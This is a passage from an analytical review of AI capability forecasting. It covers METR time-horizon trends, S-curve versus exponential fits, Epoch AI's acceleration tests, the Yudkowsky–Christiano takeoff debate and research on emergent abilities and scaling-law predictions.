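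The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) let a task's difficulty for AI rise with human completion time along any smooth curve, not just a straight line. He found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR's table puts GPT-4 at about 3.5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two years later, at 60. Much of that rise was below 30 minutes, where difficulty barely changes, so it overstates how much ability improved. Keeping up the same doubling time afterwards took larger gains in ability.

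### An S-curve through the same points

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) contains the Wharton team's flattening curve, which Alexander criticised. The team fitted an S-curve to METR's estimates for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. METR had reported that an S-curve would place the inflection point far in the future, but the team's fit placed it in the past, on 6 June 2025.

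Ge and colleagues' S-curve fits the points more closely than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. But METR fitted the logarithms of the horizons, while Ge and colleagues fitted the horizons in minutes, which makes their curve depend mainly on the last few models. A 10% error on a horizon of 173 minutes is 17 minutes, or about 300 once squared. If the curve put GPT-2's two-second horizon ten times too high, the squared error would be less than 0.1. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, because the two curves minimise different errors, and that they had no unseen data to test either on.

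They also offer a reason to expect flattening. In a second model, a system's horizon is the product of its base ability, which comes mostly from pre-training, and a boost from training in step-by-step reasoning:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base ability and reasoning ability each follow an S-curve over time. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, gains from pre-training were already slowing when reasoning models arrived and hid this.

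Ge and colleagues also prove, more generally, that if several technologies follow S-curves of equal steepness, one after another, their product grows exponentially at first. The growth rate then falls each time one of them levels off, and growth ends with the last. A smooth exponential can therefore be the product of successive S-curves, and it lasts only as long as new ones keep arriving. This resembles Alexander's account of the airspeed record, with its successive generations of engine. Ge and colleagues think that only people who know the field can judge whether another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning is coming.

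The next models did not fit the single S-curve. An S-curve levels off at twice its value at the inflection point, which here was June 2025. METR estimated horizons of 94 and 109 minutes for frontier models released shortly before and after that date, so the fitted curve should level off a little above three hours. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 within days of the last model in the data, and METR estimated its horizon at 289 minutes on the same tasks, though the interval was wide enough to include three hours. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026, the month the S-curve paper appeared, with a horizon of about 12 hours on the newer tasks, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026).

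That result was also well above the slow exponential's projection. With a doubling time of seven months, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes would have grown to less than four hours by February 2026, a third of what METR measured. The two-part model gave nearly the same projections as METR's exponential until July 2026, so it was too low as well. All these estimates are imprecise, partly because the suite contained few tasks long enough to test AI models this capable.

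Ge and colleagues wrote that they wanted "to highlight the fragility of existing forecasts of exponential growth", and they called continued exponential growth plausible, so it would be unfair to judge the paper as a failed forecast. Their S-curve does show how fragile such fits are, since it was an excellent match to seven years of data but went wrong within three months.

### Why early data cannot settle the matter

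No better fitting method would have rescued the exercise, because an S-curve and an exponential are almost identical until late. Write the logistic curve with ceiling K, growth rate r and inflection point t₀ as

y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Long before t₀ it is nearly equal to the exponential K × e^(r(t − t₀)). Dividing the logistic curve by this exponential gives

logistic / exponential = 1 − y/K

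The S-curve is below the exponential by a percentage equal to the share of its ceiling it has reached. It is 5% lower at 5% of the ceiling and 50% lower at half the ceiling.

METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, more than a fourfold range. With a single model, even the gap between logistic and exponential growth at the inflection point could be too small to detect. Combining many models allows a finer comparison, but it would not reveal a slowdown much earlier. At 15% of the ceiling, logistic growth would be only 15% slower than at the start, so a doubling time of 131 days would have lengthened to 154, which is still inside METR's interval for the trend since 2023.

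The warning period can be short. Going from 5% to 50% of the ceiling takes as long as 4.25 doublings of the matching exponential, which is a little over two years at METR's slowest doubling time and about one year at its fastest.

An estimate of the ceiling based on evidence other than the curve would help far more than another data point. It could be imprecise, because raising the ceiling tenfold delays the inflection point by only 3.3 doublings, or ten months at the fastest rate. Engineers who study power supplies or chip production might estimate a limit on compute to within a factor of ten. But nobody knows how to convert that limit into a ceiling on time horizons, which need not have one, since task length can grow without bound, unlike a test score capped at 100%.

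### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Ge and colleagues judged their curves by how well they fitted points already in the data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) describes a harder test. The researchers fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date, measured its errors in predicting later models, then added the next data point and repeated the process. They decided in advance to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months, and they checked whether leaving out observations changed the ranking.

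They used four measures of capability: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and one built from WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning problems. On all four, a straight line means steady progress, which for the time horizon itself is ordinary exponential growth.

The researchers compared eight curves. The slowest was a single straight line. Others allowed one break in the line or fitted separate lines to reasoning models and earlier models. The rest curved upwards to different degrees, the steepest being a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date. None was an S-curve. A slowdown could have appeared as a shallower second line, but the study was mainly designed to test whether progress had sped up, and it provides little evidence about a future ceiling.

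Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. Across those three, the pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, predicted best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump in performance, and their line then rose two to three times as fast as the other. But several of the upward curves predicted almost as well. Those curves would be far apart in a few years, and the data are not yet enough to tell which is right.

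WeirdML V2 was the exception, and a single straight line fit its data best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not trained them much for these conditions. The data also include only about a year of models from before reasoning models appeared, so a change of slope would be hard to detect. The three measures that did speed up mostly cover programming and mathematics. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have accelerated on tasks whose answers are harder to check. The November tests of judgement at METR partly support that warning.

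### Whether anyone could have foreseen the change of slope

The first reasoning model, OpenAI's o1-preview, came out in September 2024. METR didn't publish its time-horizon measure until March 2025, but its later estimates for older models show what an extrapolation made before o1-preview would have given. GPT-2, from February 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and GPT-4, from March 2023, had one of 5.4 minutes on METR's original tasks. Extending a line through those two points to GPT-5's release in August 2025 gives a horizon of 108 minutes, and METR measured 138 on the same tasks. With the newer tasks, GPT-4's horizon falls to 3.5 minutes and the line gives 54 minutes for GPT-5, while METR measured 214.

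The early trend line was thus either nearly right or four times too low, depending on the set of tasks. On both sets it predicted very large gains, from minutes to about an hour or two, and was much closer than the assumption that GPT-4 was near the limit. By February 2026 the error was larger. On the newer tasks, the line predicts about an hour and a half for Claude Opus 4.6, instead of 12 hours.

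The trend line could not have shown in advance that it would steepen. Training compute, the usual driver, had grown at a steady pace since 2010, and the change came from a new way of using it. Even afterwards, the change was slow to show up in the data. METR's original report suggested that progress might have sped up in 2024, but *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that this rested on only six data points. Epoch AI's test fitted each curve to earlier data only, but it still had the benefit of hindsight, because the researchers who gave reasoning models a separate line already knew that such models had arrived.

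Someone who studied the technology instead of the trend had more evidence that growth might speed up. By 2022 researchers had shown that language models solve more problems when they write out their reasoning step by step. A careful observer could have guessed that developers would train models to do this directly, and that they could expand such training quickly because they were spending so little on it. That would have justified assigning some probability to a faster slope, but hardly a prediction of when the slope would change or by how much.

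The faster growth may be temporary. Like Ord, the LessWrong post predicts that progress will slow again once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute, which the post expects in 2026 or 2027. METR's work at Anthropic so far suggests otherwise. Its researchers saw no major obstacle to further progress over the following twelve months, but they had little confidence in that conclusion, and their view of the obstacles had changed several times during the study.

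## The case that a steady trend does not say which abilities will appear

A forecaster who knew exactly how far training loss would fall over the next three years still might not know what models could do by then. This argument doesn't depend on the trend breaking. Its proponents say that people want to forecast abilities rather than loss itself, and that we lack a reliable way to predict abilities from loss.

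### From a number to an ability

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the objection in *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their book arguing that AI smarter than people would kill everyone. They accept that extending a steady line by a year or two often works. Their example of such a line is perplexity, which is the loss in another form:

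perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 7 means the model's uncertainty about the next token is the same as in a choice among seven equally likely tokens. For the 70-billion-parameter model in the *Chinchilla Scaling* example, about a hundred times more compute lowers perplexity from about 7.2 to 6.6. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that nobody can say in advance which perplexity corresponds to which level of chess skill, so developers have to run the model to find out.

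A forecast of an ability therefore has two parts. The first is a curve m(t), which gives the value of some measure at time t. The second is a mapping f from that measure to the ability:

ability at time t = f(m(t))

Arguments about exponentials and S-curves are about how the measure, m, changes. To learn f, the relation between the measure and an ability, researchers need models for which they know both. With the Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, they can estimate a benchmark's difficulty only from scores that models have already achieved. If every model has scored zero, they learn only that the benchmark is harder than some value. If nobody has tested models for the ability, they have no data for estimating f.

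They can still guess at f by comparing the new ability with ones they have measured, but such guesses can be far off. METR found that time horizons for software are 40 to 100 times longer than those for visual computer use. If both double every four months, someone who applied the software trend line to computer use would expect each level of skill about two years too early.

A two-year error is serious, but a forecast that far off can still be useful. When the measure grows quickly, uncertainty about the level an ability requires also adds less uncertainty about when it will appear. Suppose an ability needs between one and a thousand times today's training compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, it will cross that whole range in a little over four years. But the forecaster needs some reason to believe in the range, and the calculation fails if the ability depends on an idea that nobody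 has had yet.

### The abilities missing from a 2016 table

In his Epoch AI essay *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Ege Erdil (2025) argues that extrapolation is often the better method for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level. He thinks it does badly on tasks that AI cannot yet do at all, and he expects most of AI's future economic value to come from those.

Erdil's main evidence is a table that the AI researcher Andrew Ng published in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2016, listing what AI could and couldn't do at the time. Erdil notes that question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics don't appear in it. By 2025 these were the abilities people talked about most. Someone who imagined AI doing everything on the 2016 list better and more cheaply would have missed them.

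According to Erdil, economists have twice wrongly assumed that future AI would work like the AI of the time. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated which jobs computers could take over, and assumed that a programmer would have to write rules for every contingency. Deep learning soon removed that requirement by letting programs learn from examples. In the following years the most successful systems learned to predict labels from labelled data, and economists began to describe AI as a technology that lowers the cost of prediction. That description became too narrow when models began to generate text and images.

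Erdil sees the same error in a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise economic output by only about 0.7% over ten years. In Erdil's rough reconstruction of the calculation, language models could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by wages, and automation would pay for itself in 23% of those, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. Costs on these tasks would fall by about 15%, which is equivalent to a productivity gain of 17.6%. Multiplying 4.6% by 17.6% gives 0.8%. If new abilities raised the share of tasks that AI can affect from 20% to 60%, the gain would triple to 2.4% with everything else unchanged. Acemoglu's ten-year period isn't over, so his estimate has not been shown to be wrong.

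Ng's table is good evidence that a list of current AI abilities is a poor forecast of future ones. It is weaker evidence against extrapolation in general, because Ng was describing the AI of his day to business readers, and such a table would not have included a trend in compute or loss. Erdil also chose the table knowing which abilities came next. To show that another method would have done better, he would need a forecast from about 2016 that used that method and named programming or image generation, and he cites none.

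### Reasoning from the resources a task needs

For tasks beyond current AI, Erdil proposes to start from the human brain, which proves that the tasks are possible and gives an idea of what they require. He lists four things that should together be enough to match it:

- about 10^15 operations per second to run the system
- about 10^24 operations to train it, since a person lives for about 10^9 seconds before the age of 30
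- as much training data as a person takes in over a lifetime
- a learning algorithm as good as the brain's, which must be compact because the human genome is small

Developers can already supply the first three for most tasks, and frontier models passed 10^24 training operations around 2023. AI did not match people at everything then, so Erdil concludes that its algorithms are still worse than the brain's.

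He estimates how long it will take to find a better one by treating the search as a matter of compute. Evolution found the brain's algorithm using at most about 10^45 operations, a limit he takes from thermodynamics. AI developers have used perhaps 10^26 to 10^30 so far. Erdil assumes that the amount needed is equally likely to fall in each tenfold step between the amount already spent and 10^45. If total spending on compute buys a thousand times more operations by 2030, developers will cross three of those steps. Starting from 10^30, the chance of success is

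3 / (45 − 30) = 20%

Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the model, which gives a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He thinks the true figure is higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm by using more compute to train and run it.

Starting at 10^26 would only lower the result from 20% to 16%. The upper limit matters a great deal more, and it is a limit on what evolution could have used, which may be much more than anyone needs. If 10^36 operations were certain to be enough, the same formula would give 50%. The method avoids having to know how loss maps to ability, but it depends instead on how much search is needed, which is also unknown.

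Forecasting AI abilities from the growth of computing power has a short and ambiguous record. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's power at 10 trillion (10^13) operations per second. He projected that a $10 million supercomputer would reach this before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Yudkowsky credits him with getting the growth of computing power right, but says his forecast of AI failed because he left out the algorithms. On that reading, the forecast was well over a decade too early. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, instead reads Moravec as predicting human-level AI for around 2030, when the hardware would be cheap, so the forecast isn't due yet.

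Erdil's own example is Ray Kurzweil, who in 1999 estimated that the brain performs 10^16 operations per second, a thousand times Moravec's figure, and predicted human-level AI for 2029. If the price of computing halved every two years, a thousandfold difference would move the date by twenty years, so the two men's dates are similar partly because they made different assumptions about hardware and cost. Erdil therefore compares the known failures of one method with predictions from the other that nobody can score yet. His own 10% estimate will be hard to score even in 2030, because a single outcome can't refute it.

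The method also suggests an order in which abilities will arrive. According to Moravec's paradox, skills that are easy for people, such as seeing and moving, are hard for machines because evolution had a very long time to improve them. People have had much less time to evolve a talent for science, so Erdil expects AI to reach human level early in scientific reasoning. Other researchers had expected the need for such reasoning to make jobs harder to automate.

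Later evidence fits this only in part. AI progress has sped up mostly in programming and mathematics, but those abilities were already improving fast when Erdil wrote. METR's staff found nothing useful in what AI systems produced when asked to design new tests for AI, which is also scientific work. The order isn't strict either. AI became good at recognising objects in pictures before it became good at programming, apparently because researchers had so many labelled pictures to train it on. Erdil's account allows for this, since he counts both plentiful data and humans being weak at a task as advantages for AI, but he gives no way to weigh one against the other.

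### Human and chimpanzee brains

The evolution of the human brain suggests that steady growth in a quantity may not show which abilities will appear. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, another part of the supplement by Yudkowsky and Soares, compares humans with chimpanzees. Our brains are three or four times larger but have the same main parts, and we have no special module for engineering. Our ancestors' brains grew a little at a time, yet of the two species only humans have travelled to the Moon.

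Yudkowsky and Soares use nuclear fission to show how a small change can have a large effect. Each neutron in a lump of uranium sets off reactions that release k new neutrons on average, so after n rounds the number of neutrons is multiplied by k^n. Over ten thousand rounds, a k of 0.999 cuts the number to about one 22,000th, while a k of 1.001 multiplies it by about 22,000. Adding uranium raises k smoothly, and nothing unusual happens to any single neutron when k passes 1.

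Physicists could forecast this change because they knew from theory that the threshold was 1. There is no such theory of what made humans different. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest language, abstract thought, or a mixture of many things that all had to be good enough. They say we cannot tell how close AI is to any similar point, if there is one.

The comparison between human and chimpanzee brains shows that gradual growth in a physical quantity can end in a vast difference in what a species can do. It doesn't show that size was what mattered, since elephants have brains three or four times heavier than ours, and human and chimpanzee brains also differ in wiring. It also doesn't show that a three- or fourfold increase will do the same for AI. According to the supplement, GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and an unofficial estimate puts GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion. That is about a thousand times more,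 equivalent to five or six increases of the human-chimpanzee kind in four years. The models improved greatly, but no single step opened a gap like the one between chimpanzees and us.

Another explanation, from Christiano, is that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and breeding, not for being good at technology, and a trait can change very quickly when nothing has been selecting for it before. AI companies, by contrast, try to make each model more useful than the last, so he expects usefulness to rise more evenly. Yudkowsky answers that evolution did not select for engineering ability, yet fairly small changes to an ape's brain still produced engineers. To him, this suggests that small changes in an AI's design could have equally broad effects. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo examines Christiano's explanation critically but calls the arguments speculative, and says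 they moved him only slightly towards expecting very fast change.

### Whether a weaker version comes first

According to Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson in 2008, who expected AI to transform the world gradually, as farming and industry did. Christiano also argued for gradual change in written exchanges with Yudkowsky in 2021, though he expects much faster change than Hanson did.

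Christiano's main claim is that before an AI system can do something important, an earlier system will do it slightly worse. For example, he expects people to have bad programming assistants, then less bad ones, with the improvement showing up on some measure such as speed, quality or revenue. He applies this even to the largest changes, expecting the world economy to double over some four-year period (growth of about 19% a year) before it first doubles within a single year.

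He doesn't expect every trend line to stay straight. When few people work on a problem, one well-funded team can leap ahead. But once an industry is spending billions, it has already made most of the easy improvements, and progress then comes from many small steps.

Yudkowsky agrees that AI breakthroughs will have precursors but doubts that the precursors' effects will be proportionate to how much they share with what follows. Chimpanzees, for example, have most of the biology behind human intelligence but have not come a tenth of the way to reaching the Moon. He also knows of no cryptocurrency that, a year before Bitcoin, had nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. He argues that after any breakthrough, people can find some quantity that had been rising smoothly and conclude that the event was predictable, but the trend helps only those who were already watching it and knew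 what it implied.

Yudkowsky and Christiano debated this using computer Go as an example. In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program by the AI company DeepMind, beat the European champion, Fan Hui. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Yudkowsky regards this as a shock that almost nobody in the field had publicly predicted a year ahead. Christiano regards the first AlphaGo as roughly on trend. He says Go programs had gained about one stone a year since 1980. A stone is a unit of playing strength based on the head start given to a weaker player. AlphaGo was four or five stones better than the best program of 2012, and extra computing power accounted for one of those.

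Yudkowsky suspected that someone had chosen stones as the measure in hindsight because they made the graph look smooth. He thought the obvious choice was Elo, which rates players by their results against each other. Christiano replied that he was using stones only as a name for a fixed difference in Elo, and that his graph dated from 2014. The record supports Christiano on this point, since the measure existed before the event.

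However, the trend line alone did not show when a program would beat the world champion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2014 that Go programs were gaining about one rank a year and might beat the champion in about a decade. It took two years. Christiano estimated about the same rate, but he thinks the first AlphaGo was already within one or two stones of the best humans, because top professionals are closer in strength than their ranks suggest. On that view, the best humans were five to seven stones above the programs of 2012, and the trend would have reached them between 2017 and 2019. Much of Bostrom's error thus came from misjudging where the champion stood on the trend line.

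AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's 2017 successor, is harder to fit to the trend. It was about 3,200 Elo points stronger than the best program of 2012. A 200-point lead means winning about 76% of games, and Christiano thinks programs had been gaining about 200 points a year. At that rate, the progress DeepMind and others made in five years would have taken sixteen. Christiano first estimated that AlphaGo Zero was about six years ahead of the trend, then revised this to about ten after switching to Elo and allowing for better hardware. He attributes the jump to low earlier investment, since mostly small teams had worked on Go programs.

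A weaker version of AlphaGo did come first, as Christiano would expect, and its win over Fan Hui helped forecasters predict the result against Lee Sedol. After DeepMind announced the earlier win, forecasters on two prediction sites gave AlphaGo about a 65% chance of beating Lee. Yudkowsky later remembered the figure as 20%, which made the result seem more surprising than it had been. But DeepMind kept the win over Fan secret until late January 2016, so the public had only about six weeks' warning.

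### What would settle it

Katja Grace, who led the AI Impacts study of past jumps, says in *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* that the important comparison is between a new system and the one before it. A sudden leap during a model's training is unimportant if the finished model is only a little better than its predecessor. A more basic disagreement in the same discussion is whether the decisive gains will come from existing kinds of system continuing on their current trends or from new kinds with much steeper ones.

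Reasoning models are some evidence for each side. They appeared when the industry was already spending heavily, and their initial jump and faster progress afterwards look like a new system on a steeper curve. But ordinary models had already shown a weaker version of the same ability when they wrote out their steps.

To win the argument, Christiano's side would have to choose the measure in advance, say what level of it an ability requires, and be right about abilities that nobody has tested yet. Weaker versions of these abilities would also have to appear early enough for people to act on them, which did not happen in Go.

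To support his view, Yudkowsky would need examples of important abilities that arrived in well-funded fields without a useful weaker version first. He would also have to say where he expects such jumps, or at least how often, which Christiano complained he wouldn't do. When they discussed Codex, OpenAI's programming model, Christiano expected its revenue to grow smoothly. Yudkowsky said that neither five years of stagnation nor a massive leap within two would surprise him, so neither outcome would be evidence for his view.

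The narrower claim, about how loss or index scores map to abilities, is easier to test because it doesn't require predicting jumps. Researchers could ask two groups of forecasters which new tasks an untried model will be able to do, and give only one group the model's loss or index score. If that group did no better, Yudkowsky and Soares would be right that the trend line is little help in predicting new abilities. If it did clearly better, the forecasters would have used already tested abilities to learn something about the mapping, even without a theory of why it holds.

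## Whether new abilities appear abruptly and can be predicted in advance

Researchers have already tested part of this mapping, using abilities that existing benchmarks measure. They set aside the strongest models' results, predict them from weaker models' results, and compare the predictions with the actual results. This work grew out of an unresolved dispute over whether abilities appear suddenly. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews the evidence and reports that careful scoring smooths some but not all irregular trends.

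### The dispute of 2022 and 2023

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, introduced the usual definition of an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller models lack. In their examples, which came from several companies' models and covered a wide range of sizes, scores stay near chance up to some model size and then climb well above chance. They concluded that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating the smaller models' scores.

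| Ability | Model family | Parameters at which it appeared | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 8-digit numbers better by writing out the steps | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10^19 |
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Solving maths word problems better by writing out the steps | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
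| Beating chance on the MMLU exam | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Beating chance on a test of truthfulness | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

These thresholds depend on how developers train and prompt the model. After extra training to write out its steps, a LaMDA model began to do better at eight-digit sums with about 1/260 of the compute that GPT-3 needed for three-digit sums. Wei and colleagues also expected better training data to lower the thresholds.

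The last row of the table shows how experts can misread a score at chance level. When the largest GPT-3 model scored at chance on the word-meaning test, its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause and suggested building a different kind of model. PaLM later passed the test with the same basic design and about eight times the compute.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied in 2023 that many of the jumps come from the scoring rule. Suppose that an answer is L tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and the errors are independent, then

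accuracy ≈ p^L = e^(−L × loss)

because the loss on a token is −ln p. For a ten-token answer, per-token accuracy of 80%, 90% and 95% gives 11%, 35% and 60% correct answers. The table extends the example to weaker models, with the loss roughly halving at each step.

| Loss per token | Chance that a token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | 41% | 0.01% | 5.9 |
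| 0.45 | 64% | 1% | 3.6 |
| 0.22 | 80% | 11% | 2.0 |
| 0.11 | 90% | 35% | 1.0 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 60% | 0.5 |

Accuracy on complete answers would stay near zero for two steps and then rise rapidly, even though the number of wrong tokens would fall from the start. The size of the test also matters, because a model that gets one answer in 7,500 right will probably score zero on 1,000 questions.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether apparent jumps in ability depend on how performance is measured, using GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jumps became smooth curves. When they still marked each whole answer right or wrong but added many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance.

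They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks from which many of the claimed examples came. More than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench appeared under two scoring rules, one that requires an exact match and one that gives full or no credit on multiple-choice questions. This figure would mean more if we knew what share of all the tasks used those rules. LaMDA provides more direct evidence, since several of its jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when the researchers scored the probability it gave to each option.

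### Jumps that survive a different score

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models already assigned more probability to the right answers while their scores stayed near chance. But they pointed out that this did not predict where the scores would start to rise.

The all-or-nothing score may also be the one that matters. A program with one wrong token may not run, and a user who needs a correct sum gains little from a model that gets nine digits out of ten right. A rise in that score from 1% to 60% changes what people can do with the model, even if the underlying improvement is gradual. But forecasters can extrapolate that gradual improvement while the all-or-nothing score is still near zero.

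Some abilities appear abruptly even when measured with a gradual score. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested models on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval, at many points during training. They measured accuracy, the probability of the correct choice, and the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the right answer. All three began to improve only after the training loss had fallen below a certain level. Schaeffer and colleagues had also used the Brier score, though on different tasks and models, so the choice of score alone does not explain the disagreement.

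The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* also disputes that the GPT-3 jumps "evaporate" when scored differently. It questions how Schaeffer and colleagues defined a jump across BIG-Bench as a whole. According to the survey, they required the gap between the best and worst scores to be a hundred times the typical difference between neighbouring models, which could exclude changes that most people would call abrupt.

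Chance can also produce a jump. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes training small models of different sizes to add numbers, with many copies at each size. Copies of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its training data. At many sizes, the copies split into a group that could handle longer sums than those in training and a group that mostly could not. A chart with one model per size therefore shows a jump if one model comes from the weak group and the next larger one comes from the strong group. With other seeds, the same experiment gives a smooth line. Since developers train very few models at the largest sizes, a forecaster may be able to give only a probability that the next model will have the ability.

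Researchers who can look inside a model during training may get some warning. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 tiny models that differed only in their seeds and tracked when each learned to continue a pattern it had seen earlier in the text. This ability depends on an internal component that attends to the previous token. The component formed about 975 training steps before the ability appeared, or about 15% of the way through training, while the loss gave only about 50 steps' warning. A rule fixed in advance then predicted the timing within a 300-step range in 19 of 20 new runs.

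This is a single-author preprint about very small models. The warning worked only because researchers already knew the ability and its mechanism. When Howe designed a language in which attending to the previous token was useful for other reasons, the rule gave a false alarm in all ten models that could not develop the ability. Howe had to add a second signal to prevent this.

### How often scores follow the loss

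Nobody knows the mechanism behind most abilities, so forecasters usually fit a curve relating test scores to training loss. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved along a regular curve. On the other 28, scores jumped, changed direction, were very noisy, showed no trend, or got worse as the loss improved.

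Small differences in method can change whether a task appears to follow a regular trend. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, one research group's models followed a clean curve while another group's got better and then worse, although both groups had trained on the same text. The groups had set up the questions differently, including the number of answer options. On a different task, the trend seemed to be missing only because the models' losses covered too narrow a range. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that some of the 28 irregular tasks might look regular with more models or better methods.

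The relation between loss and abilities is more reliable when the training data stay the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites a 2025 result that models trained on the same data have the same abilities when their loss is the same, even if they differ in size or design. But developers usually change the data between generations, so a forecaster can't count on the next model being trained on the same data.

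### Predicting from a few common factors

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used scores on other tests instead of loss. They collected the scores of 77 public models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks, covering general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills. Three weighted averages of these scores accounted for about 97% of the variation between models. The first, a measure of general ability, accounted for nearly 80% by itself. The second mostly reflected mathematics and programming, and the third programming alone.

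For each new task, they fitted an S-curve to the three factors:

score = h × σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α)

Here S₁, S₂ and S₃ are a model's values on the factors, the β weights show how much each factor matters for the task, α shifts the curve, and h sets its ceiling and was nearly always 1. Using dozens of models makes a steep S-curve visible, whereas with five models spread over the same range it might look like a sudden step.

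Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to 47 weaker models, none trained with more compute than the smallest Llama 2 model, and predicted the scores of 30 stronger ones. They chose four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. The predictions were accurate even when the weaker models scored only slightly above chance, and their errors were much smaller than those of predictions from compute. For the two arithmetic tasks, they had to make the test harder because too many of the weaker models could already do them.

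They also published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them in September against 20 models released since, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. They report that the predictions held. They applied the method to AI agents too, predicting GPT-4's results on two agent benchmarks from models that scored at least 10 points lower. They held out only the top 10% of models on each benchmark, which was a very small number.

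In a later backtest, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) predicted 38 models' scores on six benchmarks with a root-mean-square error of about 7 percentage points using the first factor, 10 using compute, and 15 using release date.

However, the method needs a model's scores on eight standard benchmarks before it can predict the model's score on a ninth. To predict the scores of a model that doesn't exist yet, a forecaster must first predict its factors. A 2026 study of post-trained models (models given further training after pre-training) found that only the first of three such factors rose clearly with compute. Projections of compute are therefore a better basis for predicting general ability than for predicting the separate strengths that set some models apart.

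### Bringing the threshold forward

When every model scores at chance, there is no improvement to extrapolate. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, addressed this by fine-tuning small models, which means training them further on examples of the task. Fine-tuned models start to beat chance at a higher loss than models given only a few examples in the prompt, and the more examples they train on, the higher the loss at which this happens.

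They described the rise in scores with a line that is flat up to a threshold and then slopes upwards:

score = A × max(E − loss, 0) + B

B is the score at chance, E is the loss at which improvement begins, and A is the slope after that. They assumed that the threshold depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E(D) = k × (log D)^a + C

To make a forecast, they fine-tuned weak models on different amounts of data, often only a few hundred examples, and fitted both formulas together. They then reduced D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt. The resulting E is the predicted loss at which an untuned model will start to show the ability.

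They fitted the formulas to a 3-billion-parameter model saved at many points during training, and checked the predictions against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four benchmarks, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 of the true loss. They then removed the strongest saved versions to see how early the method would still have worked. The earliest successful predictions came from models with the following fractions of the compute at which the ability first appeared.

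| Benchmark | What it tests | How far ahead, in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge of 57 subjects | 4.3-fold |
| GSM8K | School maths problems | 3.9-fold |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.3-fold |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday reasoning | 1.9-fold |

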